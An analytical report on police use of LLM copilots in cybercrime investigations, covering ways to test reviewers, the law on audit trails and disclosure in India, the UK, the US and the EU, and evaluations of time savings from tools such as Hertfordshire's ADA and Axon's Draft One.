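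A trainer can measure the catch rate by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Airport security managers test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. An audit of approved notices doesn't reveal the catch rate, because the auditor never sees the errors that officers have already corrected.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a swapped digit in an account number, a citation to a superseded section or an invented password. A 40-digit account number would be too obvious to test much. The trainer should also remove something, such as the notice to Bank C, because omissions are the easiest errors to overlook. If half the drafts in a test are wrong, officers will be far more suspicious than usual, so it is better to plant a few errors among many correct drafts over several weeks.

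Ten planted errors are too few to estimate one officer's catch rate precisely. If the officer finds seven, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. If a station's officers together find 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 60 to 79 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether new training has made a large difference.

When trainers plant errors in live work, the software must block every test notice from leaving the station, even after an officer approves it. Otherwise, an invented account number could reach a bank. A force should also use the results for training and not for discipline, because officers who fear punishment for a missed error may reject every draft that looks slightly odd, which would make victims wait longer.

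Much of the College's guidance on validation suits a copilot, though it does not describe planted errors. It recommends testing every machine-learning tool on the force's own data, running a generative tool several times on the same text, and comparing its work with that of a person who does the task routinely. It also suggests showing an expert the two versions in random order and asking which they prefer. That is a weak test of accuracy, because an expert who hasn't read the interview may well prefer a fluent statement with an invented detail to a clumsy one without it. The expert should also have the source and mark the errors in each version.

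A force also has to decide in advance which results would make it stop using the copilot. The College recommends thresholds that trigger a human review, new tests and a return to the force's ethics committee. One threshold could be a single freeze on the wrong account. Officers would then write freeze notices by hand until somebody had found the cause. The College tells forces to watch for suppliers' upgrades. Repeating the tests with the same planted errors and closed cases after each upgrade would show whether the new version makes different mistakes, or whether officers miss more of them.

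### What a workable policy and training need

In October 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog, wrote to the NPCC after forces had referred officers and staff over allegations that they used AI outside the rules, such as those against a Derbyshire detective, which are unproven. The IOPC's director general, Rachel Watson, said policies must be "not just a tick box". She wants forces to design them around daily procedures, explain them regularly and update them often. She also wants training to teach people how to apply AI in practice, not only make them aware of the systems and their conditions.

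A rule should be specific enough that an officer can follow it at the end of a night shift and a supervisor can see whether they did. An example is "Before you send a freeze notice, type the account number from the complainant's own document." "Use AI responsibly" is too vague. A policy for a copilot should also name the tasks and data it allows, the person who approves each type of output, and what officers should do when the system fails.

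Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026) provides some of the necessary controls. Staff must go through a decision flowchart before using an LLM, and the forces keep a register of their AI systems. Nobody may use an LLM to support operational decisions, or to create documents that may enter the criminal justice system, without consulting the legal and information management teams and the people responsible for the process. The appropriate risk owner must then sign off the use.

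Almost everything a cybercrime copilot writes could end up in court. The consultation is a sensible precaution if it happens once for each type of use, such as drafting requests for bank records, but if officers had to repeat it for every letter, they would either stop using the copilot or quietly ignore the rule. The policy requires enough training for staff to identify errors, but does not set out a check for each type of document. One of its lists of LLMs still includes Google Bard, a name Google had dropped two years earlier, which lends some support to Watson's point about updates.

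PoliceAI and the College of Policing launched a national course on Microsoft Copilot in August. The College's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) sums up the course's principle as "Use. Check. Own." and tells officers to consider the source, sense and impact of an output before relying on it. Officers must not use Copilot to create, review or edit evidential material without specific approval.

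The course takes about ten minutes, which is enough to teach the rule about evidence but not how to tell a customer's port from a website's. An officer who will approve a copilot's notices needs to practise on closed cases with planted errors, and to practise rejecting drafts. Ogbonna and colleagues also recommend that officers periodically do the task without an LLM to keep their skills. New users could begin with requests to preserve records and move on to freezes once they can reliably find the errors. The workshop's participants similarly wanted forces to test LLMs on shoplifting before sexual offences.

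National guidance leaves many decisions to each force. Under the College's guidance, a force's policy must set the level of human oversight and quality assurance for every AI tool, and chief constables answer for the tools they authorise. The College refers forces to the NPCC's AI Playbook for the roles and responsibilities in a deployment. A government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), notes that chief officers have carried out most police AI activity in England and Wales using their own core funding, so standards can easily differ between neighbouring forces.

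IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that several forces were using commercial AI for court statements and similar work before they had finished assessing it. Thorne reports that PoliceAI, whose head told some of these forces to stop, is developing its own tools to prepare and quality-check case files, with a national rollout planned for 2027. An automatic check could catch many wrong dates and missing documents. But if the checking and drafting tools use the same model, they may well misread the same digit, so an officer would still have to open the source.

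In its published account of MahaCrimeOS AI in India, Microsoft doesn't specify a reviewer, a required check or the rank needed to approve a freeze. The Maharashtra police may have internal instructions that cover these points. If not, they could add them to the state's protocols, which the tool already uses to draw up each officer's task list. For example, a protocol could prevent the copilot from drafting the notice to Bank A until the officer has typed in the account number from Meera's note.

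## Records, disclosure and legal duties

If an officer types in the account number from Meera Joshi's note before approving a notice, a court can confirm a year later that the officer did so only if the software recorded it. The court may also need to know what the copilot wrote before the officer edited it, and whether the defence should have seen that draft. The law on police records answers some of these questions, but most of it predates police use of LLMs.

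### From the police file to the sentence

Calder and colleagues trace how LLM output could affect a criminal case in England and Wales. They list 15 police tasks, including translating interviews and writing the summary a prosecutor reads. They identify 17 risks, of which seven concern a tool's outputs, three its inputs, two its evaluation and five its engineering. Their 42 examples illustrate how these risks could push a weak case forward or hold a strong one back. Most of the examples are hypothetical, and the study doesn't measure how often any of them happens, so the longer list of output risks doesn't show that output errors are the most common.

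In one real example, Hertfordshire's statement-writing tool described a woman as having average height and brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. In a fraud case, an invented description of whoever opened a mule account could fit an innocent customer.

Suppose Kavita Pawar's phone number is on two account-opening forms, and the copilot's case summary states that she "controls" both accounts. For serious offences, the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to charge. Its prosecutor asks whether there is enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. A prosecutor who relies on the summary without opening the forms may charge her, even though the forms link her to the accounts only through a phone number.

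Kavita's solicitor then has to advise her on the strength of the case, perhaps before seeing the forms. English courts can reduce a sentence by up to a third for a guilty plea at the earliest stage, so she has a reason to decide quickly. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73 per cent of magistrates' court cases and 61 per cent of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea. After a guilty plea, the evidence is not tested at trial, and the prosecutor may present the facts from the summary. The word "controls" could make Kavita look like an organiser and lead to a longer sentence. It could also affect decisions about her prison category and parole.

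An invented detail can damage the prosecution too. If Meera signs a statement saying that she gave Rohan a one-time password, the defence barrister can read it back to her when she denies it at trial. Even if the draft is corrected before she signs, Calder and colleagues say that the faulty version should still go on the schedule of unused material, the list of what the police hold but the prosecution does not rely on. The defence could then use it to suggest that Meera has changed her story. The prosecution could best answer that with a record showing that the software, not Meera, introduced the password.

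Some errors occur when an LLM tidies the text. If Rohan threatened Meera when she refused to pay his "commission", a model trained to avoid offensive language might soften his words, even though the exact threat could support another charge. An LLM may also make two officers' statements nearly identical when it rewrites them, which would let the defence suggest that the officers colluded.

Excluding a faulty document doesn't always remove its influence. In the Crown Court, the judge can send the jury out while deciding whether to admit it. In the magistrates' courts, which conclude over 90 per cent of criminal cases, the same people decide on admissibility and guilt, so they may have read the document before excluding it.

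### An audit trail a court can use

An audit trail records, in order, who and what produced a document. For a copilot, it should contain at least the following:

| What to keep | What it lets a court establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | Whether the tool misread the original | Storage, especially for video |
| Prompts, including the vendor's built-in instructions | What the officer asked for, and whether the request steered the answer | Redacting personal data; possible objections from the vendor |
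| Retrieved passages and their dates | Whether the model had the right version of the law | Keeping dated copies |
| Model version and settings | Which system wrote the text, and whether it had a known fault | Cooperation from the vendor |
| First draft | What the software wrote before anybody changed it | Another version to review for disclosure |
| Edits, with a name and time for each | Who added or removed a statement | Many small changes to review |
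| Approver, with times of opening and approval | Who took responsibility, and whether they had time to check | Monitoring of staff |

The software should also calculate a hash of every source file, a short code derived from the file's contents. If somebody changes even one character, the code will almost certainly change, so a matching code is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since the hash was calculated.

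Suppose the retired teacher whose account the police froze by mistake goes to court. The image of Meera's note shows an account number ending in 502746, the first draft of the notice has 502786, and the log contains no edits. The court can conclude that the tool misread the digit and the officer missed it. If the first draft had the right number, the log would identify who changed it. The recorded times are also evidence. An officer who approved the notice four seconds after opening it can't have compared the number with the note, though a gap of 20 minutes wouldn't prove that the officer did.

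Prompts matter most when someone suspects fabrication, as in the Derbyshire criminal inquiry, where the allegations remain unproven. An instruction to "make it clear she knew about the fraud" is not innocent, unlike one to "put these payments in date order".

Keeping the model version doesn't let a court recreate the draft, because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. Calder and colleagues add that the version may no longer be available, or that the supplier may have closed or stopped responding. The police therefore need to save the first draft when the tool produces it, and to keep the audit trail themselves instead of leaving it with the supplier. Little could be reconstructed afterwards in the case of Cybercheck, because data was missing.

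The trail also has to cover every tool in a chain. If one program translates Meera's Marathi note and another drafts the complaint from the translation, a court needs the note, the translation and the draft to find out which program made the error. England and Wales have a national scheme for approving police interpreters and translators, and Calder and colleagues warn that an LLM's translation may not have the same standing in court as an approved translator's.

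Text takes up very little storage space. If the prompts, passages, drafts and edits for one notice take up 100 kilobytes, a station that sends 200 notices a month needs 20 megabytes for that month's records. One hour of video at 4 megabits a second takes up 1.8 gigabytes, 90 times as much.

Disclosure, the prosecution's duty to give the defence relevant material, including material the prosecution does not use, takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a fraud involves 40 banks, and the police send each bank a notice and keep the prompt, retrieved passages, first draft and edit history for each one. Reviewing those 160 items at two minutes each would take more than five hours. Officers in Hertfordshire's trial faced this burden when they had to disclose every version of a statement. Software that highlights the differences between versions would cut the reading time. Deleting the drafts would save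 more time, but it would also destroy evidence that could show where a false sentence came from.

Logging full prompts also puts privacy at risk. If an officer includes Meera's bank statement in ten prompts, the log may hold ten more copies of it. Storing a hash of the statement and a link to one protected copy avoids this, provided the link still works when the case reaches court.

### What the law already requires

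| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| India's evidence law and criminal procedure code | In force since 1 July 2024 | Electronic records and police diaries in general |
| England and Wales: disclosure law and the power to exclude evidence | In force | Relevant material, however the police produced it |
| Utah's law on police use of AI | In force since 7 May 2025 | A disclaimer and a certificate of review |
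| California Penal Code section 13663 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A label, a signature, the first draft and a short audit trail |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk police systems | Adopted, but not applicable until 2 December 2027 | Logs and human oversight, among other duties |
| European Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Draft | Interpretation of the EU Act |

India's evidence law, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, replaced the Evidence Act of 1872. Section 63 lets a court accept a computer record, such as a bank's printout, if it comes with a certificate. The person in charge of the computer signs one part and an expert signs the other, and the form has a field for the file's hash. The certificate helps to show where a file came from and that it is unchanged, but not that a copilot copied its contents correctly. A prosecutor should therefore prove Meera's payment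 with Bank B's certified statement, not with the copilot's table of payments.

Section 192 of India's new procedure code requires an investigating officer to keep a daily diary of the investigation. A court may call for the diary to help it at trial but not use it as evidence. The accused generally can't see it unless the officer uses it to refresh their memory or the court uses it to contradict the officer. If a station stores the copilot's prompts and drafts only in the diary, the defence may never learn about them.

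Under section 230, the accused receives the FIR, the police report, the statements of prosecution witnesses and the documents sent with the report. These documents do not include an unused AI draft. In *Manoj v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (2022), the Supreme Court said that the accused should also get a list of material the investigator does not rely on. It is unclear whether an unused AI draft belongs on that list, but a court could reasonably question its omission.

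In India, under section 181, witnesses do not sign statements they make to the police during an investigation, yet the defence can use those statements to contradict them at trial. If the copilot puts the one-time password into Meera's statement, she could face questions about a sentence she has never read. Reading the statement back to her and logging that this was done would be a sensible precaution.

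In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose unused material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. Under the Act's code of practice, police must keep draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. Both rules apply whether a person or an LLM wrote the draft, but Calder and colleagues find no consensus on how police should record, store and list the drafts and metadata that these tools produce.

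For many prompts, the wording of the 1996 Act suggests whether disclosure is required. A request to strengthen the case against Kavita would plainly help her defence, while a request to correct the spelling probably wouldn't. Police can't know in advance which prompts will matter, so they should keep them all and let the prosecutor decide which to disclose.

Breaking a record-keeping rule does not automatically make evidence inadmissible. Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which Calder and colleagues quote, lets a judge exclude prosecution evidence if using it would make the proceedings too unfair. If the police deleted the first draft of Meera's statement, a judge would have to consider what the defence had lost. The loss would be small if a recording of the interview survived, but much greater if the draft were the only record of what she first said. Calder and colleagues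 also mention that a court can stop the proceedings as an abuse of process.

English courts generally presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on software-generated evidence in 2025, but this did not itself change the law. The presumption would be of little use to a prosecutor relying on an LLM, because an LLM can invent a password even when it is working as designed.

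California has the more detailed of the two American laws. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires each police agency to have a policy that makes officers name the AI program in a report and state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and any video or audio used for the draft.

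The Federation of American Scientists describes the audit trail in California's SB 524 as a record of subsequent changes, but the law does not require such a record. The California Legislature's analysis for the final vote, *SB 524* (2025), notes that amendments had narrowed the audit trail. A lawyer can compare the first draft with the final report to see what changed, but may not be able to tell who made the changes or when. The law also does not list prompts or model versions among the records to be kept.

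More importantly for cybercrime units, the law covers only tools that draft reports from body-worn or vehicle camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover a copilot that drafts Meera's complaint from a handwritten note and a bank statement. The law also provides that an AI draft is not an officer's statement, which should stop a defence lawyer from presenting its mistakes as something the officer said, but does not make the draft secret.

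Utah's law has fewer requirements but applies to more types of record. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers any "police report or other law enforcement record" that generative AI wholly or partly created, which is broad enough to include a freeze notice. The record must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. Agencies must have a policy listing the tools and tasks they allow, but they don't have to keep the first draft of a record. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that a bill to amend the law passed the state Senate 28 to 0 in February 2026 but failed when the House struck its enacting clause on 6 March.

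An officer who certifies an AI-assisted report is at risk if it contains errors. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. "We do not want your officers certifying false police reports," the prosecutors wrote. The mistake might have had no bearing on the suspect's guilt, but defence lawyers could raise it whenever the certifying officer testified in later cases.

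### When a copilot is high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act will matter to any EU police force that wants a copilot and to the companies selling it, but it does not govern how police in Nagpur or Leeds use one. The Act allows "high-risk" systems if they meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on what its provider intends it to do. Annex III lists five police uses: assessing somebody's risk of becoming a victim, acting as a polygraph, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that somebody will offend, and profiling people during an investigation (SpringLex, 2024). Drafting letters is not on the list, so a copilot that only fills in notices with numbers from the file, or finds the section of law on cheating, is probably not high-risk.

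A copilot's classification under the Act can change if it judges evidence. On its website about the Act, the European Commission gives the example of software that detects manipulated recordings or documents. A copilot that labels one of Meera's screenshots a probable forgery would belong in the same category. A copilot that only points out that a payment in March came before she had heard of the app is harder to classify. It is comparing two dates, but the officer may read the warning as a judgement on whether Meera is telling the truth. The provider would have a stronger case that the tool falls outside the category if it displayed both dates and left the judgement to the officer.

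Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. Finding every form with Kavita's phone number on it is arguably just a search. Ranking her as the person most likely to run the accounts evaluates her behaviour, so it probably counts as profiling. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the similar example of a system that singles out potential suspects from a larger group.

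A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that, for example, performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never for one that profiles people. Software that puts documents in date order before an expert examines them for forgery might qualify. A tool that ranks suspects could not, because it profiles them, regardless of how its provider describes it.

Adding an approval button does not take a system off the high-risk list. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, although it may help to show that a task is preparatory. The draft guidelines also treat a product's modules as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose and influence decisions about individuals. A copilot that suggests a suspect and then drafts the notice freezing that person's account would probably be high-risk as a whole. A separate letter-writing program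 that plays no part in choosing suspects could fall outside the high-risk category.

The same money-tracing software may be classified differently depending on which office uses it. The draft guidelines exclude financial intelligence units when they analyse information as an administrative task under anti-money-laundering law, but would not exclude a police fraud squad using the software to profile suspects.

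These guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, published for consultation in May 2026, and the final version may differ. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The later date of 2 August 2028 applies to AI in regulated products, not to a stand-alone police copilot. Systems already on the market may qualify for a further grace period.

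Once the duties apply, article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias and override the output. Under article 26, a police force will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to what a reviewer needs to check a draft properly, although the Act does not specifically require the reviewer to open Meera's note.

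The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A fraud case can take longer than that to reach trial. Unless another law requires a longer period, a force should follow California's example and keep the records for as long as it keeps the document they explain.

Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, it has banned using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A copilot could therefore point out Kavita's number on the forms, but not predict from her personality alone that she will commit fraud. Organisations that use AI must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not the system is high-risk,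 but under the amended wording they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### Sending case data to an outside service

The Federation of American Scientists warns that some free chatbots train their models on what users enter, so another user may later receive details from a bank statement that an officer pasted in. A provider that doesn't train on the data can still store it insecurely. Smith and colleagues also warn that unauthorised people could gain access to sealed case files.

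A British force can breach the law as well as policy when an officer enters personal data into a private chatbot account. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires a written contract when an outside company processes personal data for the police, and the company must act on their instructions. A private account comes with no such contract. The Act also requires police to log who consulted data in an automated system and when, which overlaps with part of the copilot's audit trail. In the EU, the directive on police data continues to apply alongside the AI Act. Under the 2026 amendments, a force assessing how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the analysis.

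A contract has to specify what the vendor may do with the data. California bars vendors from selling, sharing or otherwise using police data except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. But a separate clause lets vendors access processed data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement", and a vendor might argue that this covers training its next model. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that police refuse to buy any system that trains on their data. A force could write a ban on such training into the contract instead of relying on the statute.

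India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 exempts data processing for criminal investigations from most of its duties, but not from the duty to take reasonable security safeguards. Under the government's November 2025 timetable, that duty would begin in May 2027. Until then, data security depends largely on the police's own contracts and on where the system runs. MahaCrimeOS AI uses Microsoft's cloud, whereas Maharashtra's newer platform is supposed to stay on police-controlled infrastructure. Keeping the data inside the state removes one way it could leak, but a local server still needs access controls, backups and someone to read the logs.

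A leak could also affect the trial. Calder and colleagues suggest that exposing sensitive information might make proceedings unfair enough for a judge to exclude evidence under section 78. Exclusion would probably be rare for bank records, since a leak doesn't make them less accurate, but it is a more serious possibility for a witness's account. If Meera's draft statement became public before the trial, other victims might read it, and the defence could argue that they were repeating her story instead of remembering their own.

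## Whether copilots save time and improve case files

Checking a copilot's drafts, logging them and disclosing earlier versions take up time that the copilot is supposed to save. The Nagpur police say MahaCrimeOS AI saves them a great deal of time, but nobody appears to have published a controlled test of it. Independent researchers have measured two other police tools, one for English witness statements and one for American police reports, and found no overall time saving from either.

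### The claims from Nagpur and Andhra Pradesh

| Claim | Who gives the figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nagpur: a complaint registered in 15 minutes | Lim, without naming a source | How long registration took before, in similar cases |
| Nagpur: information gathered in about a week instead of two to three months | Inspector Thakur for the old time, Lim for the new one | Similar cases at stations without the tool |
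| Nagpur: seven or eight cases a month instead of one | Lim, about Thakur alone | Other officers' figures, and what counts as handling a case |
| Andhra Pradesh: a report reviewed in 5 to 10 minutes instead of 30 to 45 | ETV Bharat, without naming a source | Whether reviewers still find the same faults |

All three Nagpur figures come from Lim's article for Microsoft. Chambers repeats the one-week claim in *Fighting cybercrime with digital assistants*, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the publisher produces her magazine with Microsoft's "support and guidance". She also writes that investigators each work on about 200 cases a month. In Lim's article, that number comes from one officer, Sangita Gawande, who said she had "seen" that many. Gawande may be counting every case that reaches her office and Thakur only those he investigates himself, but neither article explains the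 difference.

The 15-minute figure comes from a single complaint, made by a bank clerk who knew which helpline to call and arrived with statements and screenshots. A confused victim with no documents would take longer, whatever software the police used.

The week is harder to explain, because it includes the time the banks and phone companies took to reply, which a copilot doesn't control. Perhaps all the letters went out on the first day instead of over several weeks, or fewer were returned as incomplete. Both would be benefits, but good templates might achieve them too. The banks may also have been quick in this case.

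Thakur's caseload figure fits the one-week figure quite well. The average number of cases an officer has open equals the number finished per month multiplied by the months each one takes. Finishing one case a month at two to three months each means having two or three open, while finishing seven or eight a month at a week each means having a little under two. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures describe a single officer's work.

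Even a correct count of cases handled would not measure whether police handled them accurately or justly. An officer who handles eight cases but freezes a stranger's account in two of them has a higher count than an officer who handles five correctly. A case also counts as handled if police charge the wrong person. Lim mentions no arrest in the bank clerk's case, and police had recovered about a quarter of her money.

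The Andhra Pradesh figures for the Petition Through AI module imply a saving of 20 to 40 minutes per report. The module shows senior officers whether field staff investigated properly and which documents are missing. The figures come from a February 2026 ETV Bharat article about the launch of the pilot, and the article describes no test behind them. Reading a summary is naturally faster than reading the whole report, but if the module misses that nobody wrote to Bank C in Meera Joshi's case, the reviewer may miss it too. The police could test this by planting gaps in reports and having officers review half of the reports with the module and half without.

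Six British forces are piloting a similar tool, an AI agent that helps sergeants check officers' written grounds for searching people. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI enhanced supervision of stop and search* covers the pilot.

### Hertfordshire's witness-statement tool

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the first version of ADA, the Anathem Digital Assistant. Hertfordshire officers used it in video interviews with domestic abuse victims. ADA transcribed the call, then took two or three minutes after the interview to draft a witness statement. The officer corrected the draft and the victim signed it.

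The force had already paused the pilot when the researchers arrived, so they worked with test transcripts and a few closed cases. They interviewed three officers who had used ADA, along with managers, technical staff and the developer. They relied on the force's own data for the time measurements.

In those data, officers took longer with ADA. For investigations, the call lasted 6 minutes longer and the paperwork took 48 minutes longer. For calls that turned out not to involve a crime, the increases were 2 and 12 minutes. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird combine these into an average of 18.5 extra minutes per incident, or 43 to 67 minutes per shift. By contrast, DESIblitz reports a claim that the tool will save officers an hour a day.

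The 18.5-minute average may understate the problem. The evaluation doesn't show how it was calculated, but only 11 per cent of the video calls required a statement, and weighting the 54-minute figure for investigations at 11 per cent and the 14-minute figure at 89 per cent gives almost the same result (0.11 × 54 + 0.89 × 14 = 18.4). If the average was calculated this way, officers who needed a statement, which is what ADA was for, spent about 54 extra minutes.

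These figures are weak evidence about later versions because too few incidents involved ADA for a statistical test and the developers were still fixing faults. The researchers suggest that longer calls may reflect more careful questioning. Officers' opinions varied with their writing skills. One with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings, while officers who wrote well tended to spend longer correcting the draft. A fraud copilot might likewise save beginners the most time.

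The researchers compared the quality of 14 AI statements with that of 8 written by officers. The AI statements had fewer grammatical errors, averaging 3.9 against 8.8. But they were harder to read, scoring 53 for reading ease against the officers' 63, on a scale where plain English scores 60 to 70. They also used words that the victims would not have used, although a witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words.

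Most of these statements came from different interviews, but the researchers also ran a few closed cases through ADA and compared the results with the officers' original statements. In one case, the officer dated an assault to Sunday 18 February 2024, while ADA wrote only "a Sunday morning". The officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand, but ADA wrote that he took it and ended the call. ADA also wrote that he tried to strangle her, while the officer wrote that he put his hands around her neck but did not squeeze. Such differences could affect the charge, and only the recording could show which version was right. The researchers thought that half of the AI text might need rewriting.

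ADA also invented details. Besides the woman with brown hair whom nobody had described, the developers' error log includes a man's "known history of violence", the time of a threat, and clear weather with an unobstructed view. The clear view is particularly worrying because it makes the witness seem more reliable. Invented details became rarer as the developers improved the tool, but the evaluation gives no count of the statements that contained them.

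ADA created extra work after the interview too. If a case went to court, officers would probably have to tell prosecutors about at least three additional documents, then redact and supply them on request. The researchers also heard that statements went through a second check, which did not appear in the official process. They concluded that the first version of ADA had not proved the concept, but recommended continuing with the second version.

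### Trials of AI-assisted police reports

In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to write reports with Axon's Draft One and 43 to write them as usual. They published their planned analysis in advance. The police computer system recorded when officers opened and submitted each of 755 reports.

In the main analysis, reports took about 30 minutes less with Draft One, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The published standard error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The researchers had planned for report times to have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 47 minutes. The actual figure was over 500 minutes, probably because officers left some reports open for hours or days.

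The additional analyses are more informative. Using the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of extreme values, gave an estimated saving of only 2 per cent, with an interval from a 20 per cent saving to a 20 per cent loss. With the longest 5 per cent of reports excluded, Draft One added about 3 minutes, with an interval from 4 minutes saved to 10 lost. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

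The trial's results are therefore compatible with a time saving of perhaps 10 per cent, but not with the 82 per cent in Axon's publicity. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that figure comes from a testimonial by the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado, and Adams suspected the figure was "flimsy".

Draft One used GPT-4 at the time, and current models are much better. But Adams and colleagues suggest that writing quality was not the main obstacle. Many officers already used templates for the narrative, and they still had to enter every person and piece of property into separate fields. A copilot that also fills in those fields could save more time than Draft One did, if officers don't have to correct many of them.

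In a survey after the trial, however, 48 per cent of the officers who had used the tool reported saving time (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Writing at the speed of hype*). In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science, Adams said the data showed that this wasn't true. He goes slightly too far, because an average time saving close to zero could mean that some officers saved time while others lost it. Still, a police force can't estimate time saved by asking officers whether they feel faster. The COPS Office's account of agencies saving "hours" has the same weakness, since it rests on what users said.

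Impressions of quality are no more reliable. Boehme and colleagues report that supervisors in Manchester noticed better and more complete reports. But supervisors in the later blind study rated AI-assisted reports as less accurate and no better overall, according to the ACLU. Those reports also used longer words and were harder to read, as in Hertfordshire.

On the same podcast, Adams and Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, argued that officers who review a report instead of writing it will remember less of the case. Quinn's worst case is an officer who tells a court, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." Adams recommends that officers start with their own notes or outline, have the model organize them, and then edit every sentence. This would probably help officers remember the case, but it would use up more of the time saved.

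The police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One after a three-month trial. The deputy chief said that reviewing drafts used up some of the time officers saved by generating them, according to the digital rights group EFF. Techdirt reports that the Manchester department also dropped the tool in 2024. These were management decisions, not results from controlled studies, and a newer version of the tool might change those decisions.

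Results from other professions are mixed. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, cites one study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent and another in which it saved doctors about 13 minutes of note-taking per eight hours of scheduled patients. Police may save a similarly modest amount of time on some paperwork, although the doctors had volunteered to use the tool.

Britain may soon have better evidence from the College of Policing, which began evaluating CoPA, the assistant for British officers, in July 2025. The College plans to compare accuracy, assess operational effects and weigh costs against benefits. The evaluation was due to finish in March 2026, but in June the project page still listed only aims and methods. *2024-2025 Police STAR Fund project outcomes* describes a different tool. Its developers estimate that, with further development, it could halve the time officers spend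 preparing case files, but they have yet to validate this in operational use.

### Net time saved

A fair calculation subtracts all the work that comes with a draft:

net time saved = manual time − (drafting time + review time + share of drafts needing repair × repair time)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer takes 30 minutes to write a notice by hand. The copilot drafts it in 2 minutes and the officer reviews it in 8. If 5 per cent of drafts need repair and each repair takes 60 minutes, the average saving is 30 − (2 + 8 + 0.05 × 60), or 17 minutes. If 30 per cent need repair, the saving falls to 2 minutes, and if more than a third do, using the copilot takes longer on average than writing by hand.

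Repairing a notice sent to the wrong bank account includes calling the bank, lifting the freeze, correcting the case file and sending a new notice. Some handwritten notices need repair too, so a fair comparison adds that work to the manual time. If 5 per cent of handwritten notices also take an hour to repair, the manual time is 33 minutes and the copilot saves 20 minutes.

The formula also shows how careless review can look efficient. Suppose officers cut their review from 8 minutes to 2, and the share of drafts needing repair rises from 5 to 15 per cent. The true saving is still 17 minutes, but a manager who times only drafting and review will see the measured saving rise from 20 minutes to 26.

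The same calculation can include disclosure. If each notice creates three extra documents that take 2 minutes each to process, the original saving of 17 minutes falls to 11. Other people may do much of this work, so an officer can honestly report saving time while the police as a whole save little. An interviewee in Hertfordshire warned that prosecutors could not process more statements, so faster drafting would just move the backlog to them. Calder and colleagues similarly ask police to state which problem an LLM is meant to solve and to measure its effects across the whole justice system.

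The formula leaves out harm to others. An hour spent lifting a wrongful freeze counts as one hour, even if the freeze left a family without rent money for a week. A trial therefore has to report wrongful notices separately.

### The missing trial

The proposal to extend MahaCrimeOS AI to all 1,100 stations in Maharashtra is a good opportunity for a trial. The state could take 150 stations that don't have the tool and randomly assign 50 to the copilot, 50 to ordinary templates based on the same police protocols, and 50 to their existing methods. Comparing the copilot with the templates would show what the AI adds. Assigning whole stations makes sense because officers who work together share letters and advice. Officers who refuse to use the copilot should still count in its group, since some would refuse in a real rollout too.

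| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| File quality | Two prosecutors compare each file with its sources without knowing which group it came from | The writing style may give the copilot away |
| Citation accuracy | Compare the offences in the file with a list the prosecutors drew up independently | Counting only wrong citations would miss absent ones |
| Wrongful notices | Check every account, name and date against the original document | A copilot may send more notices per case |
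| Recovered money | Share of each victim's loss returned after six months | Money on hold may never reach the victim |
| Court outcomes | Files returned by prosecutors, dismissals, convictions and successful appeals | A conviction may follow a guilty plea that nobody tested |
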